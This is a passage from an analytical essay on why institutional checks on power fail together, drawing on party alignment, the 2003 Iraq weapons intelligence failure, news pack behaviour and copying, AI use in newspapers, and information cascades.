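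The figures vary widely, and even the highest is below 0.6. Other common causes, such as fear or a shared source of information, would add to it. The figures also cover only judges, and they measure votes rather than failures. A legislature whose members depend on the president's popularity may be more closely tied to party than any court. But the district court figures give little support to the claim that human checks already fail together nearly every time.

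For two judges from opposite parties, the formula gives the same number with a minus sign. They tend to be lenient toward different presidents, so when one fails to check a president, the other is more likely to succeed. Party loyalty can therefore make people safer than they would be if the checks failed independently, as long as each party controls some of the checks.

### Parties that disagree with themselves

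Elinson (2023), in *Intraparty Conflict and the Separation of Powers*, objects that Levinson and Pildes, and those who followed them, focus on the wrong division, because conflict within a party may matter more than which party holds each branch. An earlier version, *The Merits of Faction*, draws on the impeachments of Bill Clinton and Donald Trump and on attempts to reform immigration, healthcare and social security. Elinson argues that factions often stop a Congress controlled by the president's party from passing the president's agenda, and often make it hard for a majority from the other party to limit the president. This would make unified government less dangerous, and divided government less protective, than they look.

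Some of this evidence is about passing legislation, and a party that can't agree on a healthcare bill may still agree not to stop abuses by its own president. Elinson's point is stronger where a small faction can act without its leaders. In November 2025 four House Republicans joined the Democrats to force a vote on a bill to release the government's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, which Trump had resisted for months. Once the vote was certain, Trump dropped his opposition and the bill passed by 427 to 1. Four Republicans were enough because the House was closely divided and its rules let a majority of members bypass the leadership.

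Internal division also explains why Kriner and Schickler found that parties so often investigated their own presidents in the mid-20th century. The two accounts are consistent if party is a strong common cause of failure only when its members are united. In that case, the number of institutions a party controls is a poor measure of how likely they are to fail together.

### An opposition and the next election

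Party control differs from many other common causes of failure because it gives the party's opponents a reason to expose the failures. When the checks a governing party controls all ignore an abuse, the opposition can win votes by pointing it out. Kriner and Schickler (2014) argue in *Investigating the President* that congressional investigations reduce a president's public support, which makes them worthwhile for the other party. But a minority in Congress generally cannot compel witnesses to appear, so Levinson and Pildes proposed giving it subpoena power and similar tools during unified government.

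Elections can also put different parties in charge of different branches. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, including at least 258 of the 435 House seats, and take control in January 2027 (PBS News, *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats*, 2026). The incoming chair of the House Oversight Committee has already told Trump, members of his family and officials to preserve documents for several possible investigations (Stanton, *Democrats eye sweeping probes of Trump and his allies*, 2026). The prospect of losing can lead a party to check its own president even before an election. Before the November vote, Leavitt suggested that silence about the immigration enforcement agency might have become too politically risky for Republicans, because polls showed that the agency was now a liability for them (*Congress has exercised minimal oversight over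 ICE, but that might change*).

An election is a slow and incomplete remedy. Voters had to wait two years to change the majority, and an abuse can do permanent damage in that time. Legal experts told Stanton that the new majority may face legal hurdles in enforcing accountability. The election also leaves every life-tenured judge in place, and it works only if the vote is fair.

### A shared elite

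People on opposite sides of politics can have the same education, careers and friends. In Britain, *Elitist Britain* (2019), a report by the Sutton Trust and the Social Mobility Commission, found that private schools had educated 65% of senior judges, 59% of the civil servants who head departments and 44% of newspaper columnists, compared with 7% of the population. In the United States, when Amy Coney Barrett joined the Supreme Court in 2020, the other eight justices all had law degrees from Harvard or Yale. These figures don't measure whether a judge and a columnist from the same school miss the same abuses.

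A few studies have measured how officials' decisions vary with their backgrounds. Cohen and Malloy, in *Friends in High Places* (2014), found that US senators who had attended the same university tended to vote alike. This effect was close to 60% as large as the effect of home-state interests. Robinson, in *Executive Branch Socialization and Deference on the U.S. Supreme Court* (2012), studied votes in cases about executive power from 1942 to 2007. Justices who had worked in the executive branch deferred to the president more often, and those who had worked there longer deferred more. Presidents may have appointed former officials who already held such views, so the career may not be the cause.

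The best causal evidence comes from a privately funded program that taught economics to almost half of all federal judges between 1976 and 1999. In *Ideas Have Consequences*, Ash, Chen and Naidu compared the same judges' decisions before and after they attended. Afterward, the judges ruled against regulatory agencies more often, gave more conservative verdicts in economic cases and imposed harsher criminal sentences. A single program had moved many judges in the same direction, including appointees of both parties.

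None of these studies traces an abuse through a court, a legislature and a newspaper to see whether all three miss it because of a shared background, so we don't know how often this already happens without AI. Errors that come from a shared background may also be harder to correct than partisan ones. When both parties accept the same mistaken assumption, as many of their leaders did about Iraq's weapons in 2003, neither has much to gain by attacking it, and an election may only replace one leader who believes it with another. An AI model that advises both parties could lead them into the same kind of shared error, unless one party noticed that the error was hurting it.

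## What did the 2003 consensus on Iraq's weapons show about checks failing at once?

In March 2003 the United States, Britain and a few allies invaded Iraq, mainly on the grounds that Saddam Hussein was hiding chemical and biological weapons and rebuilding a nuclear program. American investigators concluded after the war that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991 and had probably destroyed its other banned weapons by 1992. Intelligence agencies, Congress, the opposition party, the leading newspapers and allied governments all had a chance to challenge these claims before the invasion, but most accepted them.

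The fullest account of the intelligence comes from a commission that President George W. Bush appointed in 2004, led by the judge Laurence Silberman and the former Democratic senator Charles Robb. The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) concluded that the agencies were "dead wrong" in almost all their judgments about Iraq's weapons. Bush had not authorized the commission to examine how policymakers used the intelligence, so its account is much weaker on the politicians than on the agencies.

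### A hundred reports from one man

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint judgment. They stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. In the late 1990s they had said only that Iraq might have them.

The change came mostly from one Iraqi chemical engineer seeking asylum abroad, code-named Curveball, who said that Iraq was producing germ weapons in mobile laboratories. German intelligence questioned him but would not let American officers interview him. The Defense Department's human intelligence service passed on almost 100 of his reports between January 2000 and September 2001. It did not try to check whether he was reliable, because it considered itself only a "conduit".

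The agencies told readers of the estimate that they had several sources for the mobile laboratories. The main source was lying. Three other people had described something similar, but each supplied a single report. One of them took his story back after the invasion. Another came through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted Saddam overthrown. The Defense Department warned in May 2002 that this man was a fabricator but never withdrew his report, and analysts were using it again by July. The four sources together therefore provided little more information than the main source alone.

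Curveball's story also changed what analysts believed about other weapons. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had been "drifting" toward the view that Iraq didn't have much of a chemical weapons program. Curveball's reports reversed that shift, because they reasoned that a country making and hiding germ weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too.

Intelligence agencies had several chances to catch Curveball. In 2001, two foreign services pointed out that satellite images showed a wall across the path that the trucks he described had supposedly taken. Analysts guessed that Iraq had put it up temporarily to fool the satellites. In the fall of 2002, according to a CIA division chief, an officer from the service handling Curveball said over lunch that he might be a fabricator, and added that the service would deny this in public. In December, the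 division chief's staff argued that the CIA should not rely on Curveball, but the agency's weapons analysts defended him and won.

Secretary of State Colin Powell then spent days trying to strip doubtful material from his February 2003 speech to the United Nations. The WMD Commission found no evidence that anyone told him about the doubts. When CIA officers finally questioned Curveball in March 2004, he could not explain the wall. He had claimed to have witnessed a 1998 accident that killed 12 workers at a germ weapons site, but travel records showed he was outside Iraq at the time.

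### Different evidence, misread in the same direction

The nuclear claim rested mainly on high-strength aluminum tubes that Iraq was trying to buy in 2001, so Curveball cannot explain it. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) thought the tubes were for centrifuges that would enrich uranium for bombs. But the tubes had the same dimensions and alloy as a rocket that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996.

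The army's experts on conventional weapons should have recognized that the tubes matched those in an Iraqi rocket. Instead, they advised that the tubes were a poor choice for rockets, without knowing the Iraqi rocket's dimensions. Their advice made CIA analysts more confident that the tubes were for centrifuges. One CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, but the agency rejected the idea in September 2002 because it had already decided what the tubes were for.

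The Department of Energy, which had the government's main expertise on nuclear technology, thought the aluminum tubes Iraq had tried to buy were probably for rockets. It still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, citing other purchases and reports that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger. The CIA and DIA would not have reached that conclusion without the tubes. The agencies therefore disagreed about which evidence supported their shared conclusion, and the phrase "most agencies" in the estimate hid that disagreement.

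The chemical weapons claim relied heavily on satellite images of trucks at ammunition depots. The US government had more than doubled its satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites between 2001 and 2002. Analysts didn't know how much the coverage had grown, and they concluded that activity had increased when they may only have been seeing more pictures.

The analysts therefore made separate mistakes about separate evidence, all in the same direction. The WMD Commission traced these mistakes to a shared assumption that Iraq was hiding weapons. After the 1991 Gulf War, the agencies discovered that they had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear program, and they were determined not to let Saddam fool them again. He kept obstructing inspectors, so it was reasonable to suspect him. But analysts came to demand proof that Iraq had no weapons, and they treated missing evidence as a sign of concealment.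 In one memorandum, the CIA wrote that "years of fruitless searches" by UN inspectors indicated that the mobile laboratories were well hidden.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, critics blamed the agencies for not sharing what they knew. More sharing would have done less to correct the errors about Iraq because, according to the commission, "most analysts were thinking the same thing."

### Congress had the dissents in its hands

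The intelligence agencies wrote the estimate because senators asked for it. The administration wanted Congress to vote on the use of force before adjourning in October 2002. One senator protested, in a speech printed in the Congressional Record, that this left only weeks for a momentous decision. The agencies wrote the estimate in about three weeks instead of the usual several months. It was about 90 pages long and included the objections of the State and Energy departments.

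A week before the vote, the CIA released an unclassified paper that was more confident than the secret estimate. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) compared the two and found striking differences. For example, the public paper left out the secret estimate's statement that there was "little specific information" about Iraq's chemical stockpile. The Senate Intelligence Committee later sharply criticized such changes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*.

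Any member of Congress could read the secret estimate, but few did. Before the 2008 presidential election, The Hill asked senators who had voted on the war whether they had read it in full, for the article *Few senators read Iraq NIE report*. Twenty-two said they had, 14 Democrats and 8 Republicans. The Washington Post had earlier put the number at six, and a former committee aide was certain that it was below ten. The committee says it has no record of who read the estimate, so nobody can confirm the number.

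Many senators relied on summaries and briefings instead. John Kerry, who voted for the war, explained that he had heard the evidence directly from senior officials. Those officials included members of the administration that was asking for the vote, so the briefings were a poor substitute for an independent check.

Reading the estimate did not always change a senator's mind. Bob Graham, the Democrat who chaired the Intelligence Committee, read it and voted against the war, citing the dissents, according to PolitiFact's *When a briefing isn't as good as a book*. Patrick Leahy also read it and voted no. But Pat Roberts read it and concluded that Iraq had the weapons, and Joe Biden, who said he had read it, voted yes. The Senate approved the use of force by 77 votes to 23, so defeating it would have required 28 senators to switch.

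Democrats controlled the Senate at the time, which should have made checks more likely if competition between parties reliably produces them, as Levinson and Pildes's theory suggests. Party mattered, since 21 of the 50 Senate Democrats voted against the resolution, compared with one of the 49 Republicans. In the House, most Democrats opposed it, though it passed by 296 to 133. But their House leader supported it, and the party never acted as a united opposition.

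Fear of seeming weak probably contributed to the vote in Congress to authorize the war. The September 11 attacks had happened a year earlier, congressional elections were less than four weeks away, and most Senate Democrats had voted against the 1991 Gulf War, which proved popular. It is hard to say how many votes this fear changed, because politicians seldom admit to voting out of fear and many sincerely believed Iraq had the weapons.

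### Confirmations that were not independent

In May 2004, after reviewing its coverage of Iraq, The New York Times acknowledged that several articles had relied too much on Iraqi exiles who wanted Saddam removed. Officials had often confirmed the exiles' stories, but the Times noted that some of those officials had themselves believed false information from exiles. A reporter who checked an exile's claim with the government could therefore get confirmation that came from the same kind of source, or even the same person.

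On September 8, 2002, the New York Times reported on its front page that officials believed the aluminum tubes Iraq was trying to buy were for centrifuges. Vice President Dick Cheney cited the article on television the same morning. Viewers could have thought that the newspaper had independently confirmed the government's case, when it had largely reported what government officials told it.

The Washington Post's review, published in August 2004, found that the paper had often put skeptical articles on inside pages, while more than 140 front-page stories focused heavily on the administration's case against Iraq. Newspapers also tend to follow one another, but these two reviews are better evidence that both papers depended on officials.

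Agreement among allied governments was weaker confirmation than it seemed, because Western intelligence services exchanged reports and even analysis without always naming the original source. The WMD Commission gives this as one reason for the services' apparent unanimity, and calls the result "groupthink" on an international scale. The agencies of Britain and Australia, which both joined the invasion, were still somewhat more cautious than the Americans about the tubes.

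The story that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger shows how hard it was to judge an ally's confirmation. In 2001 and 2002, a foreign intelligence service gave the CIA reports of a deal, including what it described as the text of an agreement. The British government then published a claim that Iraq had sought uranium from Africa, and Bush cited the British in his State of the Union address in January 2003. The reports given to the CIA came from forged documents. British officials have maintained they had other evidence, but American analysts could not examine it.

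### Did political pressure produce the estimate?

The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed any judgment. Every analyst it asked about Iraq's weapons denied that this had happened, and the CIA's own ombudsman had reached the same conclusion. But the commission found that analysts worked in a climate that discouraged doubt. In a 2004 survey, 17% of staff at the CIA's weapons center said that managers with strong views made it hard to publish opposing ones. The figure for all CIA analysts was 23%, so the problem was not specific to the weapons center.

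Critics replied that the commission had asked too narrow a question. Ellen Laipson, a former vice chair of the council that produces the estimates, wrote in the Arms Control Association's *The Robb-Silberman Report, Intelligence, and Nonproliferation* that the agencies reward analysts for working well with the officials they serve. Senior officials in the Bush administration were very sure of their views and openly dismissed others. An analyst could adapt to that without being given an order or remembering any moment of pressure. Laipson added that analysts see warning of danger as their job, and that they probably thought war was likely and described the worst that soldiers might face.

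The Carnegie Endowment's *You Can't Handle the Truth* (2005) argued that poor methods alone could not explain the leap in 2002, because the same managers using the same methods had produced more cautious estimates from 1998 to 2001. This argument fits the estimates of chemical weapons, which changed mainly in 2002. It fits the biological and nuclear estimates less well. Curveball's reports had begun to raise the biological estimates in 2000, before Bush took office, and the CIA had adopted its view of the aluminum tubes, which were evidence about a nuclear program, in 2001.

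Carnegie's other evidence was that the CIA's weapons center forced out two analysts who had pressed it to correct its mistakes. Those disputes came after the invasion, so they show that managers resisted correction but do not prove that anyone had shaped the earlier estimate. More telling evidence came from a Department of Energy analyst, who denied any pressure but told the commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear program.

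The Senate Intelligence Committee had investigated first. In July 2004 it found that the estimate's main judgments "either overstated, or were not supported by," the underlying reports, according to Kerr's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (2004). Its Republican chairman blamed "collective group think" (PBS, 2004). But the committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) records that the White House refused to hand over the president's daily briefs. The committee also postponed the question of whether officials' public statements had matched the intelligence. In 2008 it found that statements about the nuclear program had broadly followed the estimates but had not conveyed how much the agencies disagreed. The Heritage Foundation, which read the 2004 report as showing no political interference, pointed out that the committee had not considered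 how well it had overseen the agencies before the war.

Pressure may therefore have contributed, but the agencies could have made most of these mistakes without it. The shared assumption explains more, because it was in place years earlier and led analysts to accept weak evidence of every kind. Without Curveball, the claim about germ weapons would have been much weaker, but the nuclear claim would have survived. Most of Congress and the press repeated the analysts' errors because they relied on people who had already made them.

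### The holdouts

Several institutions and reporters resisted the consensus, for different reasons. The State Department's intelligence bureau was the only agency to dissent from the conclusion that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. Its analysts usually spent longer on one subject than analysts elsewhere, which may have helped them judge the evidence. Even so, the bureau accepted that Iraq might be making a limited effort. Its head, Carl Ford, told senior officials before the invasion that there might be no program at all, according to the Arms Control Association's *Commission Slams WMD Intelligence*. But the bureau could only advise, and it was heavily outnumbered.

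The Energy Department's experts had technical knowledge that the CIA's analysts lacked. They calculated that a centrifuge plant using these tubes would need 10,000 to 14,000 machines to make enough uranium for one bomb a year. They were right about the tubes, but their department's support for the nuclear conclusion greatly weakened their objection. The estimate also gave each agency's opinion roughly equal weight, even where one knew much more than the others.

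Jonathan Landay and Warren Strobel, Washington reporters for the Knight Ridder newspaper chain, wrote from September 2002 that people inside the government doubted the evidence. They relied more than their rivals on intelligence, military and diplomatic officials below the top ranks, who had less reason to defend the administration's case. Knight Ridder had no newspaper in Washington or New York, so its stories had less influence on politicians and other journalists. Some of the chain's own papers did not print them.

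The UN inspectors could visit the sites. Laipson argues that by the mid- to late 1990s they knew more about Iraq's weapons than any government did, and had begun to doubt that large stocks remained. American analysts found it hard to believe that a UN body could be as tough-minded as they were. Inspectors returned in November 2002 and found no evidence of stockpiles or revived programs. The UN's nuclear agency recognized the Niger documents as forgeries almost immediately, because they had wrong titles, faked signatures and a date that fell on the wrong day of the week. But the inspectors could not account for all of Iraq's old weapons, and anyone who already believed that Iraq was hiding them could explain away an empty site.

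France, Germany and Russia refused to support the invasion. Their leaders did not depend on American voters, and most of their own voters opposed the war. But not all three governments disputed the claim that Iraq had the weapons. Germany's own intelligence service had supplied Curveball's reports. France's president, Jacques Chirac, however, told the chief UN inspector that he doubted the weapons existed and thought the intelligence services were misleading one another. The three governments helped prevent the UN Security Council from authorizing the war, but the United States and Britain invaded anyway.

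Turkey's parliament had more practical power and used it to refuse to let American troops invade from Turkish soil. The troops attacked from the south instead.

In the earlier arithmetic, one working check was enough to stop an abuse. Before the Iraq war, several checks worked at least partly, and the invasion still went ahead. The dissenting agencies, the reporters and the inspectors could inform the decision but not block it. Congress could have blocked it under American law, but most members accepted the majority view. The number of dissenters therefore matters less than whether one of them can block a decision or persuade someone who can.

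### What one case can prove

Iraq is good evidence that human institutions can fail together, across two parties and several countries, without any AI. But people who write about shared error often choose Iraq because the checks failed, so we can't infer much from it about how often such failures happen.

One total failure is strong evidence against full independence, but it barely helps us tell a correlation of 0.6 from one of 0.8. Suppose again that five checks each fail 10% of the time, that their failures follow the beta-binomial model, and that they face a hundred decisions as important as the one to invade Iraq. If the checks were independent, the chance of at least one total failure in the hundred would be about 0.1%. At a correlation of 0.3 it would be 54%, at 0.6 it would be 97%, and at 0.8 it would be almost certain.

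Each check's failure rate could also be higher than 10%. If each failed half the time on questions of war and secret intelligence, five independent checks would all fail about 3% of the time. The outcome in Iraq fits either explanation, but the commission's reconstruction favors correlation, because it traces the same informant and the same assumption from one analyst to the next.

The commission also found that the same agencies had judged Libya's nuclear and chemical programs largely correctly, and it concluded that the Iraq failure was neither typical of their work nor a freak event. But its comparisons cover only the agencies, not Congress, the press or allied governments. To estimate how often all these checks fail together, researchers would need to list the occasions when they could have failed, and only then find out which ones ended badly. The list would have to include false claims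 that an analyst or editor stopped early, most of which the public never heard about.

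## How alike is news coverage, and is AI making it more so?

Reporters for competing newspapers often write the same story without anyone telling them to. Timothy Crouse of Rolling Stone saw this among the journalists who followed the 1972 presidential candidates, and described it in his book *The Boys on the Bus*. In his review of the book, *Baying At the Heels of the Campaign Pack*, Philip Weiss recounts how they gathered around Walter Mears's typewriter to discuss the angle he had chosen. Mears worked for the Associated Press, which supplies stories to newspapers across the country. The other reporters feared that their editors would criticize them if their opening paragraphs differed from his.

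Their fear was reasonable. R.W. Apple of The New York Times wrote an accurate appraisal of a crucial vote at the 1972 Democratic convention, and his editors killed it because it didn't match the standard account. An editor far from the event has little besides other reporters' stories to judge a reporter by, and so can find it hard to tell whether one who disagrees with all the others is right.

Crouse thought that outsiders did some of the best work. Cassie Mackin, a television reporter whom the all-male pack kept at a distance, said outright on air that one of President Nixon's allegations was false. Bob Woodward and Carl Bernstein, who broke the Watergate story, worked on The Washington Post's city desk. White House reporters could have learned more from disgruntled officials in other departments, but they had little time to find them because they had to stay at the White House in case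 a story broke. These are one writer's anecdotes about one campaign, so they are better evidence of how packs form than of how common they are.

### When officials stop arguing

Reporters also depend on officials for much of their news, which can tie the press to the institutions it is supposed to watch. In *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States* (1990), the political scientist Lance Bennett proposed that journalists "index" the opinions they report to the range of views among powerful officials. Newspapers cover the debate when officials disagree, but when officials agree, critics outside government mostly disappear from the news unless they protest or break the law. This can happen even when journalists are neither timid nor biased. Quoting officials is quick, and reporters can defend it as democratic because many officials are elected.

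Bennett tested the idea on The New York Times's coverage of Nicaragua from January 1983 to October 1986. President Reagan wanted Congress to fund the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, and the House of Representatives resisted for about three years. Two coders read the index entries for 2,148 news articles and opinion pieces, and noted who took a position on contra policy and which side. The news articles contained 889 such opinions. American officials and government bodies supplied 604 of them, and Americans outside government only 139.

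In the spring of 1986, the White House and its allies accused House members facing reelection of being soft on communism, and congressional opposition to the policy fell from 19% of the opinions in the Times to 5%. Opposition on the paper's opinion pages also fell to the bottom of its earlier range, although polls still showed that most of the public opposed the policy. Over the whole period, the correlation between opposition in Congress and opposition on the opinion pages was 0.63 or 0.76, depending on how Bennett measured it.

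That correlation could arise if the same events moved both Congress and the editors. The 1986 episode is better evidence, because the main change was in the political pressure on Congress. But it concerns one newspaper and one foreign policy issue, and Bennett expected indexing to be most consistent in foreign policy. Research on other foreign crises has found a similar tendency, though reporters sometimes turn to foreign sources for opinions.

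In the tax case, indexing would mean that the newspaper and the committee are not separate checks. A committee chair who protects the minister by holding no hearing also leaves reporters without an official critic to quote, so the newspaper fails partly because the legislature has failed. Levinson and Pildes similarly argued that judges have less to work with when Congress stays silent. Bennett argued that even Watergate coverage followed divisions among the president, Congress and the courts. Crouse's account gives more credit to two reporters outside the pack. Both may be right, since a reporter can start a story that grows only when officials take it up.

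### How much newsrooms copy

The internet let editors watch throughout the day what their rivals were publishing. Boczkowski, a communications scholar, and a co-author studied how often Argentina's leading newspapers covered the same stories, in print over a decade and online over the course of a day. The print papers became more alike after their websites began publishing stories as events unfolded. The online papers also became more alike as each day went on, which fits with editors copying one another. An economic crisis during the same decade may explain part of the change in print, although neither of the two main papers laid off large numbers of full-time journalists.

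Boczkowski also spent time in the newsrooms. Nieman Lab's *The news we get is McDonald's* (2010) describes an employee known as the "cablera", who spent all day watching competitors' websites and other feeds and sending updates to colleagues who had to produce six to eight stories a day. They could get into trouble for missing a rival's story, but not for repeating it. In a review of Boczkowski's book, Elisheva Weiss (2011) points out that the overlap he found was in hard news, meaning politics, economics and other public affairs. These are also the subjects on which a newspaper is most likely to act as a check on power.

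Boczkowski counted shared stories, while Cagé, Hervé and Viaud (2017) measured shared text in *The Production of Information in an Online World*. They collected everything that France's main news media put online in 2013, about 2.5 million documents from newspapers, broadcasters, websites and news agencies. They used one program to sort the documents into 25,000 stories and another to search each document for passages that had appeared in earlier coverage of the same story.

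Only 32.6% of the text was original, so each new passage appeared about three times on average. More than 73% of the documents about these stories contained some text from another outlet. Much of this was legitimate, because newspapers pay news agencies for the right to reuse their dispatches. Excluding agency text, the average share copied from other outlets was 16%, and only 3.4% of documents credited the competitor they had copied. The program detected only exact matches, so newsrooms copied more than these figures show.

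Outlets also copied quickly. A quarter of stories reached a second outlet in under four minutes, which leaves almost no time to check anything. A reader who finds the same claim on six websites may be reading six copies of one report, much as the exiles' claims about Iraq seemed to have several confirmations.

Copying can also help the press act as a check, because an abuse that one newspaper exposes damages the minister more when every newspaper prints it. The danger is that fewer people look for abuses. Suppose a newspaper that investigates has a one in five chance of discovering the order to audit opposition donors. If five newspapers investigate independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 67%. If only one investigates and the other four copy it, the chance falls to 20%, though all five will carry the story if the order is found.

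Newsrooms have some reason to keep investigating because original reporting attracts readers, which lets outlets recover some of its cost. Cagé and colleagues estimate that original text made up only a third of what the outlets published but received between 45% and 61% of online news reading.

### Papers on opposite sides

Other research has found less evidence that the web made newspapers more alike. *Is the Internet Homogenizing or Diversifying the News?* (Powers and Benson, 2014) compared the front pages and home pages of three leading newspapers each from the United States, Denmark and France, just before the 2008 financial crisis. The American papers differed from one another more online than in print. Powers and Benson suggest that the web made them compete for the same national readers, which gave each a reason to stand out.

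They measured each newspaper's mix of topics, authors and kinds of article, whereas Boczkowski asked whether newspapers covered the same stories. Two newspapers could give politics the same share of the page but report different scandals, or report the same scandal but give politics different shares, so both results can be right.

Newspapers with opposing politics can still cover much the same subjects. In *All News is Bad News*, Baumgartner and Chaqués Bonafont examined about 100,000 front-page items from Spain's two largest newspapers between 1996 and 2009. El País is close to the Socialists and El Mundo to the conservative People's Party. The shares of attention they gave to 23 broad topics had a correlation of 0.98, and their coverage of particular topics rose and fell in the same months. They differed when they named parties, each concentrating more on the failings of the party it opposed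 than on the successes of the party it favored.

This kind of rivalry is useful in a check because, whichever party governs, one major newspaper is looking for its faults. Judges from opposite parties similarly tend to be strict with different presidents. Rivalry helps less when both parties accept the same mistake, or when the governing party's supporters don't believe anything the other side prints. The Spanish study covers only one newspaper on each side, so it can't show whether papers on the same side follow one another closely. If they do, a country with ten newspapers could have little more than two independent views of its government.

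### How much of the news AI writes

AI wrote at least part of about 9% of American newspaper articles in the summer of 2025, according to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025). The researchers ran 186,507 articles from 1,528 newspapers through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram labeled 5.2% as AI-generated and about 4% as a mixture of human and AI writing.

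Some of the researchers work for the company that makes Pangram, but when they tested it on 5,029 opinion articles from before the release of ChatGPT, it flagged only five as AI-generated. In a sample of 1,000 articles, a rival detector agreed with 98% of Pangram's "human" labels and 78% of its "AI-generated" ones, so the true share is somewhat uncertain.

AI writing was much more common at small newspapers. Pangram flagged 9.3% of articles at papers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% at larger ones. Among owners, the rate was above 15% at Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media and below 1% at Hearst. Weather reports had the highest average likelihood of AI writing, about 28%, compared with 5% for crime and justice and 4% for war. National newsrooms, which do much of the work of investigating the federal government, were therefore publishing little AI text in 2025. But a small paper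 may be the only one that covers its town council, so if its reporting gets worse, no other newspaper may notice.

At the largest newspapers, AI appeared mostly in opinion articles. Between June and September 2025, Pangram flagged about 4.5% of opinion articles in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal, compared with 0.7% of their news articles. Politicians, executives and scientists writing as guests used AI most, while veteran columnists hardly used it. The flagged share of opinion articles rose from 0.1% in 2022 to 3.4% in 2025, and AI use has probably grown since. If AI models narrow the range of arguments in public debate, as the Toronto-led draft predicts, the change may appear first in guest articles.

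Readers seldom know which articles AI helped to write. Russell and colleagues examined 200 articles flagged for AI use, each from a different newspaper, and found that only seven disclosed it. They found no public AI policy at 186 of the newspapers. An editor who wants to confirm a rival's report therefore can't easily tell whether both newsrooms relied on the same model.

The 9% figure covers only AI writing that a detector can recognize. If a reporter asks a chatbot to summarize a court filing and then writes the story alone, the story counts as human, even if the summary left out the most important page. Russell and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Radcliffe in which over half of journalists used AI to edit their work and about a third used it to generate text. AI writing can also enter an article through quotations. In one human-written article about a school grant, Pangram identified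 a quotation as AI-generated, and the reporter had probably received it that way.

### The same words, the same stories or the same mistakes

AI could make newspapers more alike in their wording, their choice of stories, or their mistakes. Similar wording matters least, because two newspapers can describe a court ruling in nearly identical sentences and both be right.

Comparing wording is also becoming a less reliable way to detect copying. The French study found copied text by looking for exact matches, but a reporter can now have a model rewrite a rival's article in seconds. If researchers repeated the study today, they might find a higher share of original text even if newsrooms were doing less of their own reporting.

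The choice of stories matters more, because a newspaper usually fails as a check by never printing the story. AI might push newsrooms toward the same stories if they all asked similar models which documents to look at, in effect sharing one "cablera". AI might instead let a small paper search records that nobody had time to read. The heavy use of AI for weather reports is compatible with either outcome, since an editor can use the hours saved for an investigation or cut the job.

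The evidence on errors is more worrying, though it covers how often errors happen, not whether newspapers share them. Russell and colleagues checked 100 articles that Pangram had labeled AI-generated and 100 it had labeled human. They found at least one hallucination (a fluent statement that is false or unsupported by its source) in 41% of the AI articles and 5% of the human ones. Small newspapers publish more AI text and may have fewer editors to check it, which could explain part of the gap.

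Typical errors in the audited articles included invented quotations, wrong statistics and wrong dates. If two models each invent a quotation, they will probably invent different ones, so anyone who compares the articles can see that something is wrong. But if both models learned the same outdated idea of what the law requires from similar training data, both articles could repeat it and seem to confirm each other. If 41% of AI-written reports contain an error, two reports of the same event could share an error anywhere from 0% to 41% of the time. The audit can't narrow that range because it compared articles with the facts, not with one another.

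Newspapers can also share an AI error by printing the same article, even if they don't use similar models. Russell and colleagues found AI-generated answers in *Dear Annie*, an advice column that many newspapers' websites carry. Advance Publications, which owns several large regional news sites, often shares articles among them. A mistake in a shared article reaches readers across the chain whether a person or a model made it, but AI can make the mistake more likely.

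To measure whether AI makes newspapers err together, researchers could list events whose facts they can establish from public records, such as court rulings and audited accounts, before reading any coverage. For each event, they would record which newspapers reported it, what each left out and exactly what it got wrong. After setting aside text taken from news agencies and rival papers, they could count how often two newspapers made the same mistake and compare that count with the number expected if the papers erred independently, given each paper's error rate.

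To test whether AI is making news coverage more alike, researchers would need to follow the same newspapers before and after they adopted AI. They would also need to follow newspapers that never adopted it, because the news itself changes from year to year. This comparison group would also help avoid a problem that Jo and colleagues met, where a blind spot shared by similar models looks like a question that is hard for everyone. Records of how reporters used AI would be more informative than an AI detector, because they could show whether a model chose the facts or only corrected the grammar.

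An experiment could better isolate the effect of AI. Researchers could give reporters the same thick file of government documents, with a minister's order to audit opposition donors buried in it. They would randomly assign the reporters to groups of five. In some groups, nobody would use AI; in others, all five would use the same model; and in the rest, each would use a different model. To test how well the press works as a check, the researchers would compare how often all five reporters in a group miss the order.

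## How do fear and hidden opinions make checks give way together, and recover together?

Fear can stop people from saying what they know. A reporter might find an order buried in a thick file, understand it and still not write about it, because the last person who crossed the minister lost a job. This differs from an honest mistake, such as missing the order. Most of the people who were wrong about Iraq, for example, believed what they said. Fear can also silence many people at once, because they judge the danger of speaking partly by how many others have spoken.

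In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) based a theory of revolution on the idea that people who dislike their government tend to hide it while the opposition looks weak. He calls this preference falsification, which means publicly stating a view one does not hold, usually out of fear or to fit in. People weigh the discomfort of lying against the harm they might suffer for being honest, such as a lost promotion or a prison sentence. That danger falls as more people speak out, because a government can punish one critic more easily than a thousand. Each person who keeps quiet therefore makes honesty more dangerous for everyone else, and each person who speaks out makes it safer. As a result, a government that looks secure may lose its support after a slight rise in visible opposition.

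### Hiding a view and changing it

People can also agree in public because they have sincerely learned from one another. In 1992, the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch called this an information cascade.

Suppose officials decide one after another whether an order is lawful. Each has studied it and reached a private conclusion that is right 70% of the time. Each can see the earlier decisions but not the reasoning behind them. If the first two officials call the order lawful, the third should agree even after privately concluding the opposite, because two opinions outweigh one. The fourth official then learns nothing new from the third's decision, so the fourth should agree too, and so should everyone after that.

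If officials follow their own reading whenever the evidence is evenly balanced, such a group settles on the wrong answer about 16% of the time, no matter how many officials join. A majority vote among eleven officials who decided separately would be wrong only 8% of the time.

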